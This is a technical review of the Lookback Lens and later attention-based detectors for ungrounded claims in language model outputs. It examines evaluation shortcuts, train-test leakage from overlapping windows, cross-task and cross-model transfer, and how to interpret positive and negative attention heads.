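Length alone does little to help a logistic regression separate the two classes. An average over 100 tokens varies less than an average over 4, but a linear classifier relies on the classes having different typical values, and length doesn't change the typical value of a head that behaves the same throughout.

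A span's position can affect its lookback ratio, because the ratio drifts as the output grows. For example, if a head always puts 60% of its attention on a 900-token prompt, its average ratio over a 100-token response is about 0.075, leaving out the first token, where the ratio is undefined. Over tokens 80 to 84, the average is about 0.119, more than 50% higher, even though the head's split of attention hasn't changed. If ungrounded claims tend to come late in a response, the classifier can use this drift to help detect them. Chuang and colleagues give no figures on where in the responses the marked phrases occur.

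A more systematic problem is that every grounded example, by construction, includes the first or last token of its response, while marked phrases usually include neither. The researchers left out the text between two marked phrases, which is also grounded and would have made a good comparison because it is often short and comes from the middle of the response.

The undefined ratio of the first token could add to the problem. If the code set it to 1, as in *LEMON*, this would raise the average ratio of many grounded examples but few ungrounded ones. Suppose a marked phrase covers tokens 11 to 15. For the same head, the 10 grounded tokens before it would have an average ratio of about 0.107, and the marked phrase would have about 0.020. Almost all of the difference would come from the first token, which would shift every head's average in the same direction. Chuang and colleagues do not state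 how they handled this token, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The kind of word could also affect the results. Some heads may behave differently whenever the model writes a name or a number, even a correct one. GPT-4o's instructions steer it towards marking names and numbers, while the grounded examples average them with a lot of ordinary prose. It would be fairer to compare unsupported names and numbers with supported ones.

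The classifier could be relying on any of these shortcuts and still score well on the other task. Chuang and colleagues constructed the spans in the same way for summaries and answers, so recognizing the ends of responses or the presence of a name could help on both. A simple check, which the paper does not include, would be to train a classifier on only each span's length and position. If it scored close to 0.85, most of the Lookback Lens's success on predefined spans would be in doubt.

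Windows remove part of the problem because they all have the same length and cover the whole response. With windows, the AUROC on the other task drops from 0.85 and 0.82 to 0.66, as one would expect if shortcuts had contributed to the span scores. But dilution would also lower the window scores. Vectara's entailment model, which reads only the text, drops just as far on summaries, from 0.77 to 0.57, though it improves slightly on answers. The published numbers are not enough to separate the two causes.

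### Overlapping windows and the two halves

The high window scores on the training task, 0.87 and 0.85, depend on how the researchers divided the data into two halves. If they first cut the responses into windows and then divided the windows at random, the classifier could be tested on windows from responses it had already seen in training. That would make the test much easier than assigning each whole response to one half.

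Neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so their average ratios are nearly identical and their labels almost always match. In the 100-token summary with one marked phrase, the labels differ in only two of the 92 pairs of direct neighbors. With a random division, a test window has about a three-in-four chance of having at least one direct neighbor in the training half, and an over 99% chance of sharing at least four tokens with a window there. A classifier could then do well by memorizing individual responses.

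This mistake is common. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of brain recordings, where a random split can put overlapping segments from one person on both sides and a classifier can learn that person's characteristic signal. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured the effect of cutting the windows before dividing the data. In the worst case, the forecasting error looked 19% smaller than it really was. The effect was weaker when the researchers divided the data into only two or three parts. Neither the task nor the model resembles the Lookback Lens, so the figure shows only that the effect can be substantial.

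Chuang and colleagues mention two-fold validation but do not explain how they split the data into halves. The instructions with the code do not describe the split either. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), which has a chapter on the detector, repeats the results and the brief description.

The scores suggest that the halves shared responses. The hidden-state classifier trained on summaries scores 0.83 on held-out predefined spans and 0.95 on held-out windows, even though windows should be harder to classify because many of them mix grounded and ungrounded tokens. Hidden states contain detailed information about the text, which can help a classifier recognize near-copies of its training examples. On the other task, where there are no near-copies, the same classifier scores 0.59 on windows.

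Windows provide many more training examples than spans, which could be an innocent explanation, but a test with the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat makes it less likely. Chuang and colleagues trained a Lookback Lens on about 2,500 separate questions from the Natural Questions training set and tested it on the usual questions. The task was the same, but the training and test responses belonged to different questions, so no training window could overlap a test window. The detector scored 0.93 on predefined spans but only 0.64 on windows, slightly above the 0.60 and 0.61 that the 13B detectors scored when trained on one task and tested on another.

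The two models differ, and the training questions may have come with a different selection of documents. But either difference should have lowered the span score too, and it did not fall. Retraining by Matys and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their window scores of 0.83 and 0.88 in cross-validation fell to 0.75 and 0.70 on another dataset for the same task, although a change of dataset can lower scores for other reasons.

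Overlap between the halves is therefore the most likely reason for much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.66. The 13B test suggests that the detector loses most of its accuracy on unfamiliar responses, even within the same task, whereas Chuang and colleagues attribute the 0.66 to the move to an unfamiliar task. For eight-token windows, 0.66 is the safer estimate of the original detector's performance on new text.

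## Later tests on other data, models and rival features

Other researchers have tested the Lookback Lens on new data, and their results differ widely. In one test it flagged almost nothing, while in another on the same dataset its AUROC reached 0.91. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers set up and scored their tests.

### The RAGTruth data

Both tests used RAGTruth, the human-annotated collection that includes the happy-hour overview. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the three sizes of Llama-2-Chat wrote its responses. They answered questions from MS MARCO, used Yelp data to describe businesses and summarized CNN/Daily Mail articles, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026).

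The annotators labeled each ungrounded span as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. One summary gave "April 18-19 and 25-26" as the dates of free entry to national parks. The annotators marked those dates as ungrounded because, according to the article, entry was free on only one weekend.

The three tasks differ a lot in how often errors occur and what the errors look like. The first two columns of figures cover the whole collection, and the others cover only the test set, using counts from Ogasa and Arase.

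| Task | Responses | With an ungrounded span | Ungrounded tokens | Conflicts among these tokens | Ungrounded tokens per affected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29% | 5.0% | 8% | 39 |
| Business descriptions | 6,198 | 69% | 4.1% | 49% | 13 |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 30% | 2.9% | 35% | 17 |

### Opposite results on the same data

Ogasa and Arase retrained the Lookback Lens on RAGTruth with the published code and scored it on single tokens. F1 on question answering was 0.13 with one-token windows and 0.21 with eight-token windows. It was below 0.01 on business descriptions and zero on summaries.

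These scores use attention weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generated none of the responses. The researchers ran the finished responses through it because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't expose their attention weights. Weights from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

A model reading a text may attend to different things than the model that wrote it. For example, a second model that reads "available daily from" might well attend to the opening hours in the business record, even if the writing model did not.

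But the choice of reader can't explain everything, because Ogasa and Arase's own detector used the same weights from Llama-3 and reached an F1 of 0.56 on question answering, 0.55 on business descriptions and 0.43 on summaries. It measures how much attention each token receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. Adding the lookback ratios to these features did not improve the detector.

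The two detectors also use very different classifiers. The rival detector feeds its features to a small transformer, which labels the whole sequence and takes neighboring labels into account. The researchers tried up to 200 combinations of settings for it. The Lookback Lens was an ordinary logistic regression, and they found that it had overfitted the majority class, "no hallucination".

With eight-token windows on question answering, 54% of the tokens the detector flagged were ungrounded, about eleven times the base rate, but it found only 13% of the ungrounded tokens. Few tokens can reach the default threshold of 0.5 when ungrounded tokens are this rare. A lower threshold would have caught more, but F1 alone doesn't show how many more.

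Ogasa and Arase suggest another reason, that the Lookback Lens struggles with long inputs. Inputs average 400 tokens in question answering, 788 in business descriptions and 723 in summarization.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*. They tested lookback ratios on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all of which wrote part of the collection. The AUROC for single tokens was 0.85 to 0.91 on question answering, 0.84 to 0.88 on business descriptions and 0.67 to 0.80 on summaries. The ratios worked about as well on business descriptions, which have the longest inputs, as on question answering.

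The F1 scores in the two papers are probably not comparable. Ogasa and Arase compute F1 for ungrounded tokens only, while Qi and colleagues probably average the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded tokens. Qi and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.78 for lookback ratios on RAGTruth, but one of their weakest attention baselines has an F1 of 0.48 with an AUROC of only 0.61. A detector that flags nothing would get an F1 of about 0.48 if the score were averaged this way, and zero if it covered only ungrounded tokens.

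### Why RAGTruth gives higher AUROCs

With eight-token windows, Qi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.79, 0.82 and 0.88 for the three models, averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks. These are well above the 0.66 that Chuang and colleagues found on an unfamiliar task. RAGTruth has a separate test set, so overlapping windows from the same response can't have inflated these scores. A detector trained on similar text can therefore score above 0.66 on at least some data.

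Longer ungrounded spans may be part of the reason. In the RAGTruth test set, answers with ungrounded text contain 39 ungrounded tokens on average, whereas GPT-4o marked "exact phrases or name entities" for Chuang and colleagues. A window inside a long ungrounded span contains no grounded tokens to dilute the signal.

That doesn't explain why the business descriptions still give high AUROCs with only 13 ungrounded tokens per affected response. Errors there may often involve the same details, such as opening hours or outdoor seating. A classifier could then score well by recognizing that the model is writing about opening hours, whether or not they are correct. Comparing the classifier's scores on correct and incorrect opening hours would show how much this matters.

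### Smooth and jagged attention

Qi and colleagues focused on a different feature. They argue that the lookback ratio discards the shape of attention, and that attention varies more between neighboring tokens when a model writes something ungrounded. In their example, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered a question about traveling to South America and added that the rainy season runs from "December to March", which the passage does not state. An attention head's weights over the passage had sharper peaks at "December" than at the grounded word "rainy".

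The simplest of their three measures uses second differences. For weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ on neighboring tokens, it calculates

$$d_i = a_{i-1} - 2a_i + a_{i+1}$$

and takes the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have interior second differences of 0 and 0, so the measure is 0. Weights of 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0 have differences of 0.4 and −0.4, which gives 0.57. The attention mass is 0.4 in both cases, so the lookback ratio would be the same if the weights on the output were too.

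The version that did best overall uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the list of weights as a sum of waves. The detector removes the slow waves and measures the size of what remains:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in K_{\text{high}}}|\hat a_k|^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\hat a_k$ is the strength of wave $k$, and $K_{\text{high}}$ is the set of fast waves. Each head gives one value for the input text and one for the output so far. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the logistic regression therefore has 2,048 inputs, twice as many as the Lookback Lens has.

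| Model | Feature | Question answering | Business descriptions | Summaries | HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Lookback ratio | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fast Fourier waves | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Lookback ratio | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Fast Fourier waves | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Lookback ratio | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
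| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fast Fourier waves | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The values are AUROCs for single tokens, and HalluRAG is a second question-answering benchmark. The differences are 0.03 or less, except for summaries by the 13B model. The advantage is larger with eight-token windows on the 7B model, where the RAGTruth average rises from 0.79 to 0.84. Qi and colleagues also report that their features carry over between tasks better than lookback ratios do.

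It is less clear that the new feature measures jaggedness. Doubling every weight on the passage doubles $\rho$, so $\rho$ partly measures attention mass. It is also large when a head puts all its attention on a single token, because a lone spike contains slow and fast waves in equal strength. If half the waves count as fast, a spike of 0.5 gives a $\rho$ of about 0.35, while the same mass spread evenly gives 0. But a head that copies a date from the passage would also produce a spike, so "jagged means ungrounded" is probably too simple. The feature can still be useful, because the classifier can give such a head a coefficient of the opposite sign.

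### Similar scores from many attention features

Binkowski and colleagues ran a broader comparison, on four models and seven datasets, to test their detector SinkProbe. SinkProbe calculates the average attention weight each token receives from later positions. It feeds the few largest averages from each head into a logistic regression, so it mainly picks up attention sinks.

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. The lookback ratio, in the reversed form that Binkowski and colleagues use, had the highest AUROC in one, grade-school math problems answered by Mistral-Nemo. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 and were within 0.03 of the best feature's in 25 of the 28 combinations. The largest gap was 0.06, on a set of math word problems with Llama-3.2-3B.

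Many of these gaps are smaller than the variation between parts of the same dataset. The researchers divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. For Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the lookback ratio had an average AUROC of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a difference of 0.01 is a poor basis for ranking features on such data.

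Every test in this comparison used the same dataset for training and testing, so the comparison does not measure transfer to new tasks. The labels also record whether an answer matches a reference answer, not whether a passage supports it, and most of the datasets do not test grounding. The lookback ratio reached 0.81 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, where the models answered from memory, but only 0.77 to 0.78 on SQuADv2, where they had a passage to read. This fits poorly with the idea that the ratio works by measuring reliance on a passage.

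### From one task to another

The comparison by Matys and colleagues is a harder test of the Lookback Lens because it changes both the dataset and the task. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer questions from Natural Questions and HotPotQA (which requires combining several facts) and summarize articles from CNN/DM and XSum. They used GPT-4o to label the responses, then trained detectors on either Natural Questions or CNN/DM and tested them on the other three datasets.

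They tested the Lookback Lens both with the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released and with a new classifier trained on the new responses using the released script. The main rival feature was the sum of each head's attention weights on the passage.

| Detector | Answers → HotPotQA | Answers → XSum | Answers → CNN/DM | Summaries → XSum | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
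|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, released | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Passage sum, all heads | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Passage sum, selected heads | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The values are AUROCs for eight-token windows, and the arrows point from training data to test data. The Lookback Lens works moderately well on summaries after training on answers. It is barely better than guessing on answers after training on summaries, although Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.66 for that direction.

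Something about the new prompts or responses is the more likely cause of the failure. A mistake in retraining is unlikely, because the released classifier fails in the same way. Matys and colleagues attribute the failure to the lookback ratio's use of the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the question. Summarization prompts have no question like those in question answering, so a classifier trained on summaries can't learn what attention to such a question means.

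This explanation is plausible, but unlike the lookback ratio, the passage sum also leaves out the comparison with the output and comes with an extra input for the passage's share of all tokens so far. Testing a lookback ratio that counted only passage tokens would help separate these effects.

Head selection complicates the comparison. Matys and colleagues tried several methods for choosing heads and reported the one whose AUROCs came closest to the best observed on the test sets, which makes the scores look better than they would on fresh data. The method they chose for training on answers kept about 48% of the heads and raised the AUROC on XSum from 0.58 to 0.67. With all heads, the passage sum did worse on XSum than the retrained Lookback Lens.

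Selecting heads made almost no difference when the researchers trained on summaries. The chosen method kept 96% of the heads, and the AUROCs on answers were 0.72 and 0.66 with or without selection. On these datasets, the passage sum's large advantage when trained on summaries and tested on answers therefore doesn't come from selection, although its small advantage on summaries partly does.

Matys and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, but without the Lookback Lens because its code was hard to adapt. No feature was reliably best. When detectors were trained on summaries and tested on HotPotQA answers, hidden states did better than attention on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. On Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC of one hidden-state detector fell to 0.32 in the same test, so it tended to rank grounded windows as more suspicious than ungrounded ones.

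### Models missing from the training data

A detector that needs labeled responses from every new model takes a lot of work to maintain. *LEMON* tests whether detectors can do without them. The researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth responses from five models and tested them on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. They used the original annotations for three of the models and had Qwen2.5-32B label new responses from the other three.

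| Model left out of training | Lookback ratios | Aligned lookback ratios | Token probabilities | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.616 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.663 |
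| Average | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.694 |

Each value is an AUROC averaged over the three RAGTruth tasks. Plain lookback ratios score close to chance, as expected, since heads with the same number in different models generally have different functions. The setup worsened this mismatch by putting each model's ratios in one long list and filling the end with zeros. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer and Llama-2-13B has 40, so the 33rd entry comes from the second layer of the 7B model but the first layer of the 13B model.

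Chuang and colleagues reported that a detector trained on Llama-2-7B also works on Llama-2-13B. The result here does not directly contradict this, because the classifier was trained on a mixture of five models, with one set of coefficients for all of them.

For the aligned version, the researchers matched layers by relative depth, so that layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Within each pair of layers, they paired heads to minimize the total difference between their average lookback ratios. This needs no labels from the new model, but the averages come from a single response, and two heads may have similar averages for different reasons. The gain is modest, and the probability the model gave each token, which involves no attention weights, is a better signal on average.

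LEMON treats tokens as points in a network connected by attention weights. It avoids fixed head numbers by design, so reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the score. It also uses token probabilities. Without them, its average AUROC is 0.656, still clearly above that of the aligned ratios. Attention patterns therefore seem to contain information that carries over between models, even though coefficients tied to particular heads do not.

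When the researchers checked 90 of the newly labeled responses, they found that Qwen2.5-32B, which supplied the automatic labels, often flagged supported statements, especially in question answering and business descriptions. For example, it marked a restaurant's "free Wi-Fi, outdoor seating, and take-out options" as unsupported although the record lists all three. But poor test labels can't be the main reason for LEMON's lead over plain lookback ratios, because the lead is even larger on the three models with human labels, where LEMON averages 0.730 and plain lookback ratios average 0.507.

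### An audio version

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, adapted the ratio to models that transcribe or translate speech. An ungrounded claim is then fluent text that the recording does not contain. For each head, their AudioRatio is

$$AR_t = \frac{M_t(\text{audio})}{M_t(\text{audio}) + M_t(\text{output})},$$

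where $M_t$ is attention mass. Unlike the lookback ratio, it uses sums instead of means, and it leaves out the written instructions. The researchers averaged it over the whole output and gave one value per head to a logistic regression.

They trained on 40,000 recordings from VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection, with two models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. An automatic rule based on wrong words and changed meaning labelled only 3% to 4% of the transcripts as hallucinated. In a sample that people had checked, 98% of the transcripts the rule flagged were real hallucinations, but it missed more than half of the hallucinations in the sample.

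| Model and test data | AudioRatio | Token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio, VoxPopuli | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Voxtral-3B, VoxPopuli | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, CALLHOME | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Voxtral-3B, CALLHOME | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the last column shows the better of two measures based on token probabilities. AudioRatio does well on VoxPopuli, especially with Voxtral-3B, but loses its advantage on CALLHOME, which consists of noisy conversations. With Qwen-2-Audio, it flagged 67% of the CALLHOME transcripts, although only 21% were hallucinated.

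Waldendorf and colleagues attribute these false alarms mostly to the threshold, because the area under the curve is about the same on both datasets. But the chance level rises from about 0.03 on VoxPopuli to 0.21 on CALLHOME, so an area of 0.60 is a much weaker result on CALLHOME. The threshold is certainly wrong, but the detector probably also separates the two classes less well on CALLHOME.

Transfer to another task fails here too. A detector trained on transcripts, which combined AudioRatio with three other attention measures, scored only 0.15 and 0.08 on translations, where chance is 0.05. Some of the loss could come from the labels, because the researchers defined a hallucinated translation as one in the worst 5% by an automatic quality score. When trained on translations instead, AudioRatio alone reached 0.39 and 0.38, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for the best other methods.

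When a model hallucinates, its attention can stay on the recording instead of moving to the output. In one head of Voxtral-3B, attention normally advances through the recording as the transcript grows, but during a hallucination it returned to the beginning. AudioRatio would not detect this because it counts attention to any part of the audio equally. One of the other measures is meant to detect it by comparing a head's attention over the audio at consecutive steps.

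### Models from 2025 and later

Voxtral-3B, released in 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests of a lookback-type ratio. The newest text models date from 2024. Most of the models tested have between 3 and 13 billion parameters. There is therefore little evidence about newer or larger models.

The LEMON paper tested its detector on one text model from 2025, Phi-4-mini, and several older ones. Over ten combinations of model and dataset, the detector's average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. On Phi-4-mini, however, token probabilities did better, with 0.60 against the detector's 0.55. The models answered the questions from memory, and the comparison did not include lookback ratios.

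## Which attention heads carry the signal

The Lookback Lens gives its classifier one ratio per head because an ungrounded claim can lower the ratio of some heads and raise that of others. Suppose head A has a ratio of 0.30 on grounded text and 0.20 on ungrounded text, while head B has ratios of 0.10 and 0.20. Their average is 0.20 in both cases, so it can't distinguish grounded from ungrounded text. The difference A − B is 0.20 on grounded text and 0 on ungrounded text. A classifier can use that difference by giving A a positive coefficient and B a negative one.

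A is then a *positive head*, meaning that a higher ratio counts as evidence that the claim is grounded. B is a *negative head*, meaning that a higher ratio counts as evidence that the claim is ungrounded.

The clearest measurements of how much averaging across heads weakens detection come from models that describe images. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, split each head's attention mass between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They then trained a logistic regression to detect mentions of objects that are not in the picture. Its AUROC on photo captions, averaged over six models, was 0.94 with separate values for every head and 0.84 with the heads averaged within each layer.

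Averaging also leaves the classifier with far fewer inputs, which could lower the score by itself. In another test, the researchers kept all the inputs but shuffled the values among the heads, separately for each example. The AUROC on captions still fell from 0.91 to 0.80 for one model and from 0.90 to 0.74 for another, so it matters which head a value comes from.

### The 2024 ablations

Chuang and colleagues tested how many heads the Lookback Lens needs. They ranked the heads by their coefficients in the full classifier, trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked heads, and tested them on the task they weren't trained on. The scores are AUROCs on predefined spans.

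| Heads used | Answers → summaries | Summaries → answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with the largest coefficients, either sign | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 50 with the largest coefficients, either sign | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients, either sign | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100 most positive | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 100 most negative | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| All 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The researchers conclude that predictive power is not concentrated in a subset of heads. Their results support this for a subset of ten heads, at least when the detector is trained on answers. But a detector using a tenth of the heads comes within 0.03 of the full detector in one direction and 0.01 in the other, a small gap for experiments they ran only once.

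The size of a coefficient is also only a rough guide to a head's importance. A head whose ratio varies only between 0.01 and 0.02 needs a very large coefficient to affect the result, and the penalty on large coefficients discourages that. The ranking therefore favors heads whose ratios vary a lot.

Chuang and colleagues also trained detectors on four layers at a time, or 128 heads.

| Layers used | Answers → summaries | Summaries → answers |
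|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 5–8 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 9–12 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 13–16 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 17–20 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 21–24 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 25–28 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 29–32 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The middle layers, 13 to 20, are the most useful. A detector that uses every head in either of the two middle blocks does almost as well as one that uses only the 100 heads with the largest coefficients. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), which uses a different attention feature, also reports consistently strong results from middle layers.

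### How many heads a detector needs

Matys and colleagues criticize the head ablation for stopping at 100 heads, about 10% of the total, and for using only predefined spans. They tested larger subsets on eight-token windows, using their own passage features.

Several methods of selecting heads have been tried. One adds a column of random numbers to the training data and keeps only the heads whose coefficients are larger in absolute value than that column's. Another, the Lasso, uses a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. A third does not use the classifier and keeps the heads whose values correlate most strongly with the label.

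The best results usually came from keeping about half of the heads or more, but some much smaller subsets also did well. On Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on answers scored 0.86 on HotPotQA, 0.69 on XSum and 0.71 on CNN/DM with 19% of the heads, compared with 0.84, 0.69 and 0.72 with all of them. On Gemma-2-9B, a detector trained on summaries did better on both sets of answers with 10% of the heads than with all of them (0.75 against 0.70, and 0.63 against 0.57), but worse on XSum summaries (0.62 against 0.66). The researchers picked these examples using the test scores, so the gains are probably overstated, but the results still suggest that many heads are redundant.

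Other features seem to need even fewer heads. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) measures how loosely each head's attention connects the response to the prompt. The same three heads in Llama-2-7B and the same four in Mistral-7B clearly separated hallucinated from grounded answers on all three datasets compared.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, used ten heads to find the passage token that a model is using for its answer. A logistic regression on each token's share of the passage attention had an average AUROC above 0.99 across six question-answering datasets, and using the best few heads worked better than using all of them. However, they trained the regression on cases where adding the passage had turned a wrong answer into a right one.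 Finding the source of a correct answer is probably easier than recognizing that a claim has no source.

### What positive and negative heads might do

Chuang and colleagues conjecture that positive heads specialize in reading the passage, so a claim is more likely to be grounded when these heads attend to the prompt. Negative heads may keep the output consistent with itself, which would require attending to the text the model has already written.

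In one example, Llama-2-7B-Chat invented the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century" in its answer. As it generated the phrase, the lookback ratios of the ten most positive heads fell, especially that of the top head, while those of the ten most negative heads rose slightly. This shows how the detector worked on one answer, but not what the heads do for the model.

The ablation is also weak evidence for the conjecture. Chuang and colleagues infer from the poor results with heads of one sign that a model needs both kinds of head to write factual responses. But the ablation removed heads only from the detector, not from the model, so it shows only that the classifier benefits from both.

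Even that may not hold for larger subsets. When Matys and colleagues trained on answers from Llama-2, the head selection that improved the passage sum's results on summaries kept only heads with positive coefficients. It is unclear what "positive" means here. They code ungrounded text as 1, so a positive coefficient should mean that more attention to the passage counts as evidence of an *ungrounded* claim. Yet they try to explain why these heads work by checking whether heads attend more to the passage in grounded text, which would make sense if the coding were reversed.

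### Most heads may move in the same direction

Matys and colleagues used Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, to compare each head's average attention mass on the passage in grounded and ungrounded text. On most datasets, most heads put significantly more mass on the passage in grounded text, and on some datasets almost all did.

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in self-weight, the attention weight a token puts on itself. In both models compared, most heads had a higher average self-weight in hallucinated responses. A higher self-weight lowers the lookback ratio if the rest of the attention is divided in the same proportions.

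These results seem to make it unlikely that a large group of heads attends more to the output when a claim is grounded, but the two papers on passage attention measure different things. The lookback ratio also depends on the length of the output, so it can rise while the prompt mass falls. If ungrounded claims tend to come late in a response, the same head could have less prompt mass and a higher lookback ratio during those claims.

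The t-test compares averages for one head at a time, while a logistic regression coefficient estimates what a head adds once the classifier has the ratios of all the others.

### Why the sign of a coefficient can mislead

Suppose a detector has two heads, C and D, whose ratios both rise by 0.20 between the start and the end of a response. Grounding adds another 0.10 to C's ratio and 0.05 to D's.

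| Window | Head C | Head D | C − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, early | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Grounded, late | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ungrounded, early | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ungrounded, late | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Heads C and D both have higher average ratios in grounded text than in ungrounded text (0.40 against 0.30 for C, and 0.35 against 0.30 for D). Neither head alone can separate the two classes, because an ungrounded late window has a higher ratio than a grounded early one. C − D separates them perfectly because subtracting D removes the effect of position.

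D must have a negative coefficient in any weighted sum that separates all four windows. A reader would therefore call D a negative head and might wrongly conclude that it attends more to the output when the text is grounded. Retraining without C would make D's coefficient positive.

Real lookback ratios share a component of this kind, the length factor $(t-1)/N$ in their odds. Some heads with negative coefficients may therefore only help the classifier correct for length. This would also explain why heads of one sign do worse in the 2024 ablation, because a classifier needs coefficients of both signs to subtract one head's ratio from another's.

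Matys and colleagues report that the heads in their data are highly correlated, so the problem is probably common. It also affects the labels in Chuang and colleagues' ablation. They picked the 100 heads with the most negative coefficients in the full classifier, but the new classifier they trained on those heads could have given many of them positive coefficients.

Scoring each head separately prevents correlations with other heads from affecting its score. Mi and colleagues select heads by how much the distribution of their lookback ratios differs between the two classes, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This score doesn't show which class has the higher ratios, so that needs a separate check.

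Wang, Jin and colleagues checked the direction of the association for single heads. They found heads with opposite associations within the same model and task, even when they controlled for position in the output. Opposite heads therefore exist in image models, and correlated inputs can't explain them. But for attention to the image, the direction flipped between yes/no questions and captions, which makes a permanent division into "grounding heads" and "consistency heads" less likely.

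### Testing the conjecture

A quick first step would be to compare each head's average lookback ratio on supported and unsupported names at similar positions in the output. If the heads with negative coefficients had higher ratios on the supported names, those coefficients would be an artifact of the regression.

The conjecture is also about what the heads do, so testing it requires changing their behavior. Researchers could prevent the positive heads from attending to the passage while the model writes, then count ungrounded claims. Separately, they could prevent the negative heads from attending to earlier output, then count contradictions and repetitions. If the conjecture is right, the first change should mainly increase ungrounded claims, and the second should mainly increase contradictions and repetitions. Both should increase these errors more than the same change to randomly chosen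 heads from the same layers.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) reports that erasing certain heads in vision-language models significantly lowered the probability of hallucinated tokens. The twenty most influential heads put more of their attention on text, relative to the image, than other heads did. The experiment links particular heads to hallucinations causally, but erasing a head removes everything it contributes, so the result can't show whether where the head attended was responsible. Wang, Jin and colleagues, who did not intervene on individual heads, say that the changes they found could be a cause of hallucination, a consequence of it or a partial correction.

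### Head numbers across models

Even a well-understood head in one model says nothing about the head with the same number in another. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h V^h W^h.$$

Here $A^h$ is head $h$'s table of attention weights, $V^h$ contains its value vectors, and $W^h$ is the matrix that converts its result into an update of the model's vectors. Because these updates are summed, swapping heads 7 and 12 along with all their matrices wouldn't change the text the model produces. But a Lookback Lens trained before the swap would apply two of its coefficients to the wrong heads.

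A layer with 32 heads has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders, and training from a random start doesn't favor any of them. In some models, several heads share keys and values and must stay together, which rules out some orders. Layers can't be reordered this way because each one works on the output of the one before.

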